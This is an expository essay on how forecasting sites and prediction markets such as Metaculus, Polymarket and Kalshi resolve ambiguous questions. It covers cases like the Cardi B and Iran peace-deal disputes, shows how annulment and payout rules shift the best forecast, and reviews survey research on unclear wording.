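On Metaculus, users state probabilities and earn scores, but they don't bet. Any user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the best proposals. Each question has resolution criteria and a background section, and the criteria override the background if the two conflict. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and prefers one about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. Readers of a good question should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies its terms.

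Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. Since April 2023 they have had two ways to close one without scoring anybody.

| Result | What happened in the world | The question | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | Clear | Covers what happened | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Unclear, because reports conflict or are missing | May be perfectly clear | No |
| Annulled | Clear | Fails to cover what happened | No |

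On Metaculus, "Ambiguous" usually means that the facts are unknown rather than that the wording is unclear, so a better source could settle the question. A question with two readings, one true and one false, should be resolved as "Annulled".

One of the three main reasons Metaculus gives for annulling a question is that it was underspecified, so an outcome occurred that the criteria didn't cover. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes such a case on Polymarket, a site where people bet on such questions. The 2024 World Blitz chess championship ended with both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi declared winners, but the market's rules allowed only one outcome to be true.

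Other questions rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. One asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question's writer meant the first such feature and didn't know that Facebook already had one. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, though nobody seems to have doubted what Facebook had done, so "Annulled" would fit better today. Metaculus contrasts it with a hypothetical question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030, which everyone understands to mean another detonation after those of 1945. Readers have to infer whether a question of the form "Will X happen by this date?" means "for the first time" or "again".

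The third reason is that a question can be lopsided, with a clear way to resolve Yes but none to resolve No. For instance, a leak could prove that a company had secretly done something, but perhaps nothing could prove that it hadn't. If the only realistic results are Yes and annulment, forecasters gain by predicting Yes whatever they believe.

In all other cases, administrators follow the written text as closely as they reasonably can. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, since they define how forecasters have agreed to be scored. If two careful readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Their forecasts are also of little use to others, because they answer different questions. Administrators sometimes clarify a question while it is still open, usually early on, when few forecasts depend on the old wording. They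 demand stronger evidence from people who first complain about unclear wording after a question closes. This seems wise, because by then forecasters can see which reading would help their score.

A question's wording doesn't always settle what it is about. A question on the number of COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC", the US public health agency, may concern the agency's figure or the actual number of deaths, with the agency as a convenient source. Metaculus admits that in many cases it isn't clear which the author intended.

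Metaculus names a Resolution Council in advance for the questions it judges most important, roughly the top 1% by potential impact. The council is a person or group with the authority to choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria. This makes an annulment less likely, but the question can still be read in several ways, and forecasters have to guess which reading the council will adopt.

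### How often questions fail

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. That figure presumably includes older questions that Metaculus closed because the facts were unclear, since it had no separate category for annulment before 2023.

Bosse and colleagues wanted a benchmark for machine-written questions. They gave AI agents with web access 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, and had them propose forecasting questions. The agents produced 14,073 rough questions and then wrote exact criteria for each. Another agent, the ambiguity checker, graded each question "bad", "meh", "good" or "great" on whether it could be resolved unambiguously, and only those graded "great" passed. A second checker applied the same standard to overall quality, and a third had to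 be very certain that an AI agent could find the answer. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, about 11% of the original number. All were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

Expert forecasters rated 149 of the surviving questions and judged 12 (8.1%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully. An expert also resolved a random sample of 100 by hand and found that 3 needed annulling. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two never published the required figures, so none of the three failed because of unclear wording.

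From those 3 cases in 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They say this compares favourably with Metaculus. But the interval includes 8%, and their questions had only about three months to develop problems, whereas some on Metaculus run for years. The sample is also weak evidence about wording, because finding no wording failures in 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

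The experts' figure was 8.1%, yet no question in the sample failed because of its wording. The samples were small and the experts' category also covered other flaws, which may explain some of the gap. A gap is also to be expected because a question with two readings causes trouble only if events make one true and the other false. "Model M is aligned" has two readings whatever M does, but a judge would have to choose between them only if they gave different answers. If every question on a site had two readings that disagreed in only one outcome out of twenty, the site would annul about 5% of its questions and appear well run. An annulment rate therefore measures how often readings disagreed, which may be much less often than questions had more than one reading.

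Whether a question is annulled also depends on how willing the judge is to annul. Bosse and colleagues had three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolve all 1,499 questions, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for the 131 on which the agents disagreed. This system annulled only 5 questions, or 0.3%. The human expert annulled three in the sample of 100, a rate that would mean about 45 in the full set. The system annulled one of those three and resolved the other two as Yes or No. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499, because they tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources.

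### Disputes on Polymarket

Prediction markets let people bet on the same kind of question. A contract usually pays $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so traders read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome after the event, and it becomes final unless another person challenges it. After a second challenge, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA decide the outcome. They argue on a public chat server and then vote over two to four days, with one vote per token (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Trading in the contract continues throughout this process.

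*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket contracts had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025. Polymarket has grown so fast that these are still a tiny share of its contracts. The company told Devor that 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the previous 12 months. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) found that 1,634 of the 529,408 contracts with the necessary records, or 0.31%, had been challenged at least once. Those contracts accounted for 8.6% of the money traded.

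The rate varied widely with the source that a contract relied on for its answer.

| What settles the contract | Share challenged |
|---|---|
| An automatic price feed on a blockchain | 0.08% |
| A sports official | 0.15% |
| A financial data feed | 0.26% |
| Only the contract's own description | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Whether a person or outlet mentions a keyword | 1.64% |

Keyword contracts, which depend on whether someone says a particular word, can be ambiguous. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) describes a contract on Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, on whether the announcer of a college football game would say the word "turf". Whoever wrote the contract was probably thinking of the noun, meaning grass. After a hard tackle, the announcer said that the defender "turfs him", and the price of Yes immediately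 began to climb from 25%.

A dispute doesn't prove that the wording was unclear, however. Traders challenged 0.40% of contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall over 15 minutes, an above-average rate, although such contracts leave little to interpret. People who are about to lose money also have a reason to look for another way to read the question.

### Whether Cardi B performed

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" during the Super Bowl halftime show on 8 February 2026. She appeared with several other celebrities on the front porch of Bad Bunny's set, where she danced and moved her lips to the words. She had no microphone, and viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing.

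| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Money traded on all possible performers | $47.3 million | About $10 million, over half of it on Cardi B |
| Original rule | Performing includes dancing, but dancing without singing or playing an instrument is not a performance | She "performs live and in person" |
| Who settles disputes | Kalshi's own staff | UMA token holders |
| Result | Last traded price: 26 cents for Yes, 74 cents for No | Yes |

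Two clauses in Kalshi's rulebook appear to contradict each other. *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* reproduces a trader's ingenious attempt to reconcile them. The rulebook defined the verb "performs" as including dancing, whereas the later list of exclusions concerned the noun "performance". The trader argued that the noun referred to Bad Bunny's show, which was obviously a performance, and that Cardi B only needed to dance in it as a guest. This reading fits some of the text, but the rulebook also counted guest appearances in which the performer sings or plays an instrument as performances, which would be odd to specify if dancing were enough.

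Kalshi adopted the stricter reading, ruling in its settlement notice that celebrities who had danced in the background without visibly singing or playing had not performed. That left the factual question of whether Cardi B had sung. *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (Front Office Sports, 2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the decision, she might only have been mouthing the words. On this account, Kalshi's problem was closer to what Metaculus calls "Ambiguous" than to a case for annulment, and a recording from beside her might have solved it. Kalshi instead used a rule that let it pay everyone at the last price before it stopped trading, which was 26 cents. The show was over by then, so Kalshi based its decision largely on traders' guesses about what it would decide.

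Polymarket added a note that Cardi B would count as performing if she took part in the show without singing, and the contract resolved as Yes. Some traders complained that the note had appeared only after the show. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that a Kalshi trader who had bet on Yes asked the US regulator for $3,700. The law firm Steptoe advised market operators to test their wording in advance against cases such as surprise appearances and partial participation.

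Two people with identical expectations about Cardi B's appearance could sensibly have paid different prices for the two sites' contracts, because dancing was enough to satisfy only one of them. Anyone who compared the prices before the game could therefore have mistaken a difference in the contracts' terms for a disagreement between the sites' users about her plans.

### A permanent peace deal

The contract on peace between the United States and Iran had much more careful rules, but it still led to one of Polymarket's largest disputes. It asked whether the two countries would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by a given date. Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?* reproduces the full text. An agreement qualified if it explicitly indicated that military hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or used equivalent language. Explicitly temporary agreements didn't qualify, such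 as a temporary extension of the two-week ceasefire of April 2026. The countries could sign or formally adopt a written agreement, or both could publicly confirm that they had definitively reached one.

In mid-June, President Trump announced that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum reopened the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days and committed both sides to negotiate a final settlement in that time. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, called it an immediate and permanent end to military operations, as 杨 reported in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*. On 17 June, after the deadline of the most contested contract, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like how things went, the United States would go back to shooting.

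Traders who had bet on No made two main arguments. They pointed out that the formal signing didn't take place until 17 June, two days after that contract's deadline. This is the weaker argument, because the rules accepted public confirmation without a signature. They also argued that an agreement with a 60-day clock was temporary, and here the wording does allow two readings. If "permanent" describes the stated end of hostilities, a document that declares the fighting over for good can qualify even if it leaves Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later. If "permanent" describes the whole deal, an interim memorandum can't qualify, whatever it says about hostilities.

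The rules seem to favour the first reading, since they define a permanent peace deal entirely in terms of hostilities. But someone who looked up the price to find out whether the war was over for good would have wanted the second. The author had excluded temporary agreements but apparently had not foreseen a memorandum that was provisional in some parts and described as permanent in others.

Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*, reported that traders had put nearly $354 million in total into the contracts, which had several deadlines. The 15 June contract alone had drawn more than $120 million by 17 June, and more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Polymarket settled on Yes. By July the total had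 reached almost $480 million, and some of the losers planned to sue, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026). One of them calculated that the seven largest token holders controlled more than half of the votes in the dispute.

UMA voters lose tokens if they are in the minority, so each has a reason to join the side that looks likely to win. Their near-unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence that "permanent" had a clear meaning than the same agreement would be among people who voted privately with nothing to lose.

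### Prices that forecast the judge

Traders put about $12 million into another contract, "Will Trump talk to Xi Jinping in March?" Two weeks into the war with Iran, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

On the evening of 29 March, the price of Yes climbed to 96.5%. Devor found no fresh news of a conversation that could explain the rise. The price had risen because a UMA voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "Yes" on the chat server. Polymarket then clarified that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two men had spoken in March. Dozens of voters switched sides, the price collapsed, and the contract resolved to No.

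The 96.5% was the traders' forecast of the vote. Anyone who took it as the probability of a phone call would have been badly misled, because no one had learned anything about Trump or Xi that evening. The contract could be read as asking whether the men had spoken or whether credible reports would confirm that they had. Suppose a trader is 90% sure that they spoke and certain that no further confirmation will appear. The contract is worth 90 cents if the trader expects the voters to use the first reading, and nothing if the trader expects them to use the second. If the trader thinks the two readings are equally likely, the averaging rule makes it worth 45 cents. That price is sensible for a trader but would mislead a newspaper reader who wants to know whether the men spoke.

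The same gap between an event and its confirmation caused a dispute over a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any before 31 May 2026. The Block reports that the contract resolved to No, although traders objected that the company had sold some before the deadline and disclosed the sale only afterwards. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes a trader's complaint that disputes are often less about what happened than about how the largest voting blocs will vote.

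Some of these voters also had money on the result. In a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA holders had decided, Devor found 36 in which at least one voter had an active bet, and in every case the vote matched the bet. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, replied that these votes were too small to have changed any outcome. Voting power is also concentrated, and Outlook Money reports that nine wallets cast about half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. A trader with a sound view of the facts and the wording could still lose by misjudging how the owners of those wallets would vote.

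### Whether anyone could have known

The writers of these contracts missed readings that later led to disputes, even though they had money and reputation at stake. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models could spot such readings in advance. Four models were given only the rules and dates of 549 contracts that traders had disputed and 549 that they hadn't. The best model sorted 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and two of the four did worse than guessing.

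The models did far better after the event. Wen and colleagues let five models search the web for information from before the final ruling on 259 disputed contracts, and the best model agreed with the ruling in 89.58% of cases. This suggests that the relevant reading is much easier to find once there is an actual event to apply the words to. It doesn't prove that the rulings were correct, since the models may have found the same public arguments that swayed the voters.

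Some features of a contract's wording are associated with disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro compared contracts on similar topics from the same period and found that each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with a clause for unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of those without one. Such clauses probably don't cause disputes, because contract writers tend to add them when they expect trouble, and among contracts that had them, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. Wen and colleagues, who studied a much smaller set of contracts, go too far in concluding that wording plays no decisive part in disputes and that they come mainly from events and conflicting reports.

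These patterns identify risky kinds of contract but not the particular contracts that will be disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, Mahrous and Di Pietro's model ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. But if Polymarket had reviewed the 5% of contracts that the model ranked riskiest, it would have caught only 27% of the disputes, and more than 98% of the contracts it reviewed would not have been disputed.

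Vague words make prediction harder when the outcome is a borderline case. In 2025 Polymarket asked whether President Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. Anyone could see in advance that "suit", like nearly every noun, has borderline cases. This wouldn't have mattered if he had worn only military clothes, or a navy two-piece with a tie. But he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called the outfit a suit, while others disagreed because it lacked a tie or a matching set. The contract resolved to No. Trading on it totaled $237 million, according to The Defiant.

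### The questions nobody gets to ask

All these rates come from questions that had already passed some inspection. Metaculus's moderators reject or rewrite proposals that depend on opinion, so its records contain no annulment of "When will the United States collapse?" Bosse and colleagues' checkers discarded most of the questions their agents had written before anyone counted failures. A Kalshi spokesperson told Devor that the company tries to prevent disputes by writing provisions for every possible scenario, and its contract on Cardi B presumably went through that process.

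The low failure rates are therefore a poor guide to unedited claims. A conceptual thesis such as "People have free will" would never reach a forecasting site in that form. "Model M is aligned" would probably reach one only after a moderator replaced "aligned" with a named test, a date and a pass mark. That edit would remove the broad reading as well as the ambiguity. In a survey or a meeting, people usually vote on the original sentence. If the answer depends on the reading, no trader has a reason to complain, and the disagreement may look like an ordinary difference of opinion about M.

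## How the rule for unclear cases changes the best forecast

Suppose a forecasting site publishes "Model M is aligned" without clarifying it. The person in the example still gives 0.4 to M doing as asked everywhere, 0.5 to M doing so only in tested situations, and 0.1 to M failing even there. The site will resolve the question as Yes in the first case and No in the last. The two readings give different answers in the middle, or split, case, so her best forecast depends on how the site would resolve the question in that case.

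To compare the possible rules, we can ask what she should pay for a ticket that pays $1 on Yes and nothing on No. If the ticket pays s in the split case, it is worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × s + 0.1 × 0 = 0.4 + 0.5s.

| Rule for the split case | What the ticket pays (s) | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| Annul the question and return the buyer's money | The price paid, p | p = 0.4 + 0.5p, so p = 0.80 |
| Count it as No | 0 | 0.40 |
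| Pay half | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 |
| Pay the last traded price | The last price, p | p = 0.4 + 0.5p, so p = 0.80 |
| Let a judge pick the reading | 1 with probability j, otherwise 0 | 0.4 + 0.5j |

Her opinion of M is the same in every row.

### Annulment

A site that scores forecasts has no money to return, but the result is the same. An annulled question adds nothing to her Brier penalty, so if she announces p, her expected penalty is

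0.4(1 − p)² + 0.1p² = 0.5 × [0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p²].

The part in square brackets is the expected penalty of someone with a credence of 0.8, who minimizes it by announcing 0.8. The same argument works for any proper scoring rule, so the best forecast is always the probability of a clear Yes divided by the probability of any clear answer, here 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

Under annulment, the best forecast is therefore a conditional probability, the chance that the claim is true *given that the readings agree*. Metaculus uses annulment this way in its "conditional pairs". A question in such a pair might be "If it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" If today stays dry, Metaculus annuls the question, so forecasters should give the chance of rain tomorrow given rain today. Annulling split cases has the same effect on the question about M, although the condition there is unstated.

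None of the philosophical rules gives 0.8. Field's comes closest, with 0.4 for "M is aligned" and 0.1 for "M is not aligned". Annulment scales these up to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add to 1, which removes the shortfall that Field used to represent indeterminacy.

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the equivalent of annulment is called N/A. It returns every trader's stake and takes back any profit from earlier sales. Only moderators or staff can use it, and Manifold tells question creators not to count on it. Polymarket sometimes gives refunds at its discretion. According to Polymarket Guide's *Refunds*, the most common kind returns the initial cost, for instance when a contract had faulty rules or the rules changed after launch.

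If annulment is possible but not certain, the best forecast lies between two rows of the table. Suppose she expects the site to annul half of all split cases and resolve the rest as No. The chance of a No resolution is then 0.1 + 0.25, or 0.35, and her best forecast is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.35), or about 0.53.

### The last traded price

Under Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), if the company can't determine whether a contract's criterion was met, it may pay holders the last traded price. A contract last traded at 10 cents would then pay 10 cents for Yes and 90 cents for No. If Kalshi considers that price unfair, a committee of its board decides how to divide the money.

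This rule gives 0.80 only if trading stops before anyone learns that M is a split case. Otherwise the last price may differ from the price she paid. If she expected it to fall to 26 cents, as it did for Cardi B, she should pay only 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.53. Once traders are sure that the case is split and that Kalshi will pay the last price, a ticket is worth the price of the final trade. Any price is then justified if traders expect it to be the last one, so the price carries no information about M.

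Kalshi now applies the rule to deaths in a way that avoids this problem. *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* (Breen) describes a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a given date. Trading continued for a while after reports of his killing in February 2026, but Kalshi settled at the last price before his death. It reimbursed traders' net losses and then wrote the rule into its general rulebook. A contract on PredictIt, a smaller American site, counted death as leaving office and resolved as Yes.

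Suppose two traders agreed that Khamenei had a 6% chance of dying in office before the deadline, a 4% chance of leaving another way and a 90% chance of staying. A contract that counts death as leaving would be worth 10 cents. A contract that pays its pre-death price if he dies in office would be worth 0.04/0.94, or about 4 cents, because its price reflects the chance that he leaves given that he doesn't die in office. The traders could therefore pay different prices for the two contracts while agreeing on the probabilities.

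This kind of rule can also make a contract more useful. A Kalshi contract on whether a golfer will make the cut pays the last fair price if the player withdraws before teeing off. Its price is therefore a forecast of how well the golfer will play, excluding the chance of an injury beforehand.

### Counting unclear cases as No

Kalshi's basic definition of a result is a strict default, under which the result is Yes if the outcome meets the contract's criterion and No otherwise. If the criterion for M is that the claim be true on both readings, the best forecast is 0.4. This is the probability that M is determinately aligned, and Field's rule gives the same value for "M is aligned".

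A No ticket on the same contract, however, is worth 0.6 because it also pays in the split case. Field's figure of 0.1 for the negation applies only if the site lists "M is not aligned" as a separate question with its own strict default.

A site could instead count split cases as Yes by default, which would raise the forecast to 0.9. Choosing which side bears the burden of proof can therefore move the forecast by 50 percentage points.

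A narrow definition works much like a strict default. *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on a US invasion of Venezuela. American forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and many traders expected the contract to resolve Yes. Polymarket ruled No because the contract required operations intended to establish control over territory. The contract's price had therefore been a forecast of an attempt to take control of territory, and a reader worried about any American attack would have needed a different forecast.

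### Paying half or some other share

If the rule pays half in the split case, the best forecast is 0.65. This equals Smith's expected degree of truth if the claim is half true in that case, and it equals the average across readings with equal weights. The best forecast is also 0.65 under a Brier score if the site sets y to 0.5 in the split case.

The first version of Augur, a prediction market run by software on a blockchain, used this rule. According to *Getting Started*, a guide to the site, Yes and No shares were each worth half the full payout if a question was invalid. This can reward bad writing, because someone could write a question about a nearly impossible event, include a flaw that makes it invalid, buy Yes shares for 2 cents each and collect 50 cents for each. The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020) reported that the second version would close a loophole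 that allowed scams with invalid questions.

Polymarket also allows split payouts, except in what it calls negative-risk markets, where exactly one of several outcomes wins. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* explains that the 50-50 result is for cases where nobody can verify the facts, not a fallback for unclear wording. When traders expect this result, the price often settles near 50 cents, so a price of 50 cents can mean either that Yes and No are equally likely or that traders expect a split payout.

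Manifold lets a question's creator resolve it to any percentage. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this for events that only partly happened, which a creator might judge to be "75% YES". If a forecaster expects 75% in the split case, her best forecast for M is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.775. Of these sites, Manifold comes closest to Smith's theory, because a creator could choose a higher percentage for a model that failed in fewer untested situations.

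The same post suggests that if a creator promised to judge a market by personal opinion and then disappeared, the market should resolve to the probability that the creator would have said Yes. This doesn't change the fair price for a trader who agrees with the estimate, because a certain 20 cents has the same expected value as a 20% chance of a dollar.

### Letting a judge choose

If a judge picks the reading, the best forecast is the probability that the judge says Yes. The averaging rule already gave this probability as 0.65 for a judge equally likely to adopt either reading, 0.5 for the judge who became stricter after seeing M fail, and 0.9 for a charitable judge.

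Most sites allow some use of this rule. On Manifold, the person who created the question is usually the judge. A Resolution Council judges Metaculus's most important questions. Kalshi can refer a contract to its board's Outcome Review Committee, which has full discretion and 24 hours to decide. On Polymarket's international site, disputes go to the UMA voters.

Forecasting the UMA vote can require predicting how Polymarket's staff will clarify the question. Polymarket may publish clarifications after trading begins, provided they don't change the question's "fundamental intent", and it asks voters to take them into account. Shepstone cites an analysis which found that UMA voters had never overturned a clarification. On Polymarket's separate American site, the company's own team decides outcomes. The best forecast for the same sentence could therefore differ between the two sites.

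### Why 0.8 misleads, and what to publish with it

Under annulment, the right forecast is 0.8, but the probability that M is aligned is 0.9 on one reading and 0.4 on the other. A company that relied on the 0.8 when planning to use M for new tasks would think M twice as likely to be suitable as the forecaster does. It couldn't detect the error by checking the forecast for "M is not aligned", which would be 0.2, because the two forecasts would add up to 1 as they do for a clear claim.

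New evidence can make the error worse. If an audit rules out failures in the tested situations, the question can no longer resolve as No, so her best forecast is 100%, even though she still thinks M is more likely than not to fail somewhere outside its tests.

A site that annuls unclear cases should therefore publish the chance of annulment beside the forecast. Multiplying each forecast by the chance that the question will not be annulled recovers the probabilities of a clear answer:

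- **Clear Yes:** 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4
- **Clear No:** 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1

If all the annulments come from split cases, a reader can also work out that the probability is 0.4 under the strictest treatment of the claim and 0.9 under the most generous. If the site expects annulments for other reasons, such as a false assumption in the question, it should say so.

Forecasters can supply the extra number by answering a second question, "Will the site annul the first one?" This second question always has an answer, so a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to answer it honestly.

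The plan for Augur's second version, described in *Getting Started*, would have put a market price on the same thing by making Invalid an outcome people could trade, with Yes and No shares worth nothing if it occurred. For M, fair prices would be 0.4 for Yes, 0.1 for No and 0.5 for Invalid. The first two are Field's numbers, and the third is 1 minus their sum. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019), in *Augur*, count a question as invalid if none of its listed outcomes is correct or if its wording is ambiguous or subjective. Whoever creates a question pays a deposit and loses it if the question proves invalid, which gives them a reason to write clearly. The size of the deposit depends on the share of recent questions that were invalid. That share is an average over many questions, but readers need the chance that the particular question they are reading is invalid.

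### When annulment is rare enough to ignore

Sites annul few questions, and for many questions the rule for unclear cases makes little difference to the forecast. Each fair price in the first table is the chance of a clear Yes plus some fraction of the chance of a split case, so changing the rule can't move the forecast by more than the chance of a split case.

| Claim | True on both | Split | False on both | If annulled | If counted as No | If paid half | If counted as Yes |
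|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M is aligned | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| A carefully edited question | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.798 | 0.79 | 0.795 | 0.80 |
| A rare disaster | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| People have free will (Nora) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

For the carefully edited question, the forecasts under all the rules are within one percentage point of each other, a smaller difference than most people could distinguish in their own opinions. The rare disaster has the same 1% chance of a split case, but its forecast can be eleven times as high under one rule as under another. Anyone using such a forecast to decide how much to spend on prevention would need to know which rule applied.

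The reply fails completely for conceptual theses. Sites have low annulment rates partly because moderators remove claims of this kind, and people argue about such theses largely because they think it likely that one reading is true and the other false. Nora is certain that people have free will on the weak reading and gives 40% to the strong one, so she gives 60% to a split case. If split cases are annulled, her question can never resolve as No, and she should forecast 100%. Someone who shares her certainty about the weak reading but gives the strong one only 1% should also forecast 100%.

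More evidence wouldn't necessarily help either. If Nora learned that determinism is true, she would reject the strong reading and be certain of a split case. The formula for annulment would then give 0/0, and she would have no reason to prefer one number to another because nobody would score her forecast.

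## How survey wording changes the answers

A forecasting site eventually has to decide what its question meant, but survey researchers rarely do. If two respondents read a question differently, the researchers keep the question and combine both answers as if they were opinions about the same thing.

Suppose all respondents share the credences in the example, 0.9 for the narrow reading of "Model M is aligned" and 0.4 for the wide one, and each notices only one reading. If half of them notice each, their average answer is 0.65. If 70% notice the narrow one, the average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, which is ten percentage points higher even though nobody has changed their mind about M. A survey average therefore works like the averaging rule, except that the weights are the shares of respondents who happened to adopt each reading.

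### Lamps, butter and walking

Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?*, measured how often people misunderstand ordinary survey questions. Professional interviewers telephoned 43 people with questions from large US government surveys. The respondents answered on behalf of fictional people, using documents such as receipts and floor plans, so the researchers knew which answers were correct under the government's official definitions.

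Some interviewers had to read each question exactly as written and let the respondent interpret it. Survey organizations commonly require this so that interviewers don't influence the answers. The other interviewers could explain the official definitions, whether or not the respondent asked for help.

One question was whether someone had bought household furniture. This is easy to answer if the receipt is for an end table, but harder if it is for a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes.

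| Correct answers | Interviewer may not explain | Interviewer may explain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases, such as the table | 97% | 98% |
| Hard cases, such as the lamp | 28% | 87% |

The respondents had the facts in front of them on the receipt, but they needed to know what the government meant by "furniture". A short explanation usually solved the problem, though interviews with these explanations took more than three times as long.

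Schober and Conrad deliberately chose hard cases, so the 28% isn't an estimate of how often people misread real surveys. They later interviewed a national sample twice about people's own homes and purchases, using fixed wording in the first interview. Respondents changed their answers about twice as often when the second interviewer could explain the questions as when the interviewer could not.

In *How Unclear Terms Affect Survey Data*, Fowler (1992) used trial interviews to find seven health questions with poorly defined terms, then compared answers to the original and rewritten versions. One question asked on how many days a week people had butter. When the new version excluded margarine, the share who said they never had butter rose from about a third to more than half. Another asked about regular exercise but left open whether walking counts. Most people will answer such a question without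 hesitation, so getting few complaints is poor evidence that they all understood it the same way.

### A 30% chance of rain

The number in a claim can be ambiguous too. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, stopped pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York and asked what that forecast means. People explained it in their own words and also judged three suggested meanings:

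- **Days:** it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.
- **Time:** it will rain for 30% of tomorrow.
- **Area:** it will rain in 30% of the region.

Meteorologists use the chance of rain to mean the share of days with similar conditions on which at least a trace of rain falls. Most people chose this reading only in New York. In each of the four European cities, people judged it the least appropriate of the three readings. They generally preferred to read the figure as the share of the day it would rain, followed by the share of the area. New Yorkers had been getting such forecasts for decades, while people in Athens had rarely seen them.

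Someone who chooses "time" expects about seven hours of rain, and someone who chooses "area" is sure that it will rain somewhere nearby. Neither is expressing doubt about whether it will rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that forecasters always state what the percentage is a percentage of. This advice also applies to the survey of AI experts discussed below, in which researchers reported a share of people as a probability.

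### Allowing people to reject the question

Surveys seldom let people answer that a question is unclear, but the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, did. Besides accepting or leaning towards any of the listed positions, its 1,785 respondents could answer that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, that they held an alternative view, or that they were undecided.

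The options "too unclear" and "no fact of the matter" correspond to different problems. A philosopher who thinks "free will" has two readings, and doesn't know which one Bourget and Chalmers meant, has a reason to call the question too unclear. A philosopher who thinks nothing settles the answer, as Field does about "heavier than", could choose "no fact of the matter".

Few philosophers used either option for the question on free will. About 59% accepted or leaned towards the view that free will is compatible with determinism, 19% thought we have free will but that it is incompatible with determinism, and 11% thought we have none. The remaining 11% or so include the undecided and people with alternative views, so at most about 11% rejected the question. Yet philosophers know the weak and strong readings of "free will" well. Most respondents presumably picked the reading they thought best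 and answered that. If so, the 59% figure reflects both their views about people's abilities and their views about what "free will" should mean.

### Wording effects without a second reading

Wording can also change answers when everyone understands the question in the same way. The best-known example is anchoring, in which people's estimates are drawn towards a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the wheel didn't change what anyone took "African country" to mean.

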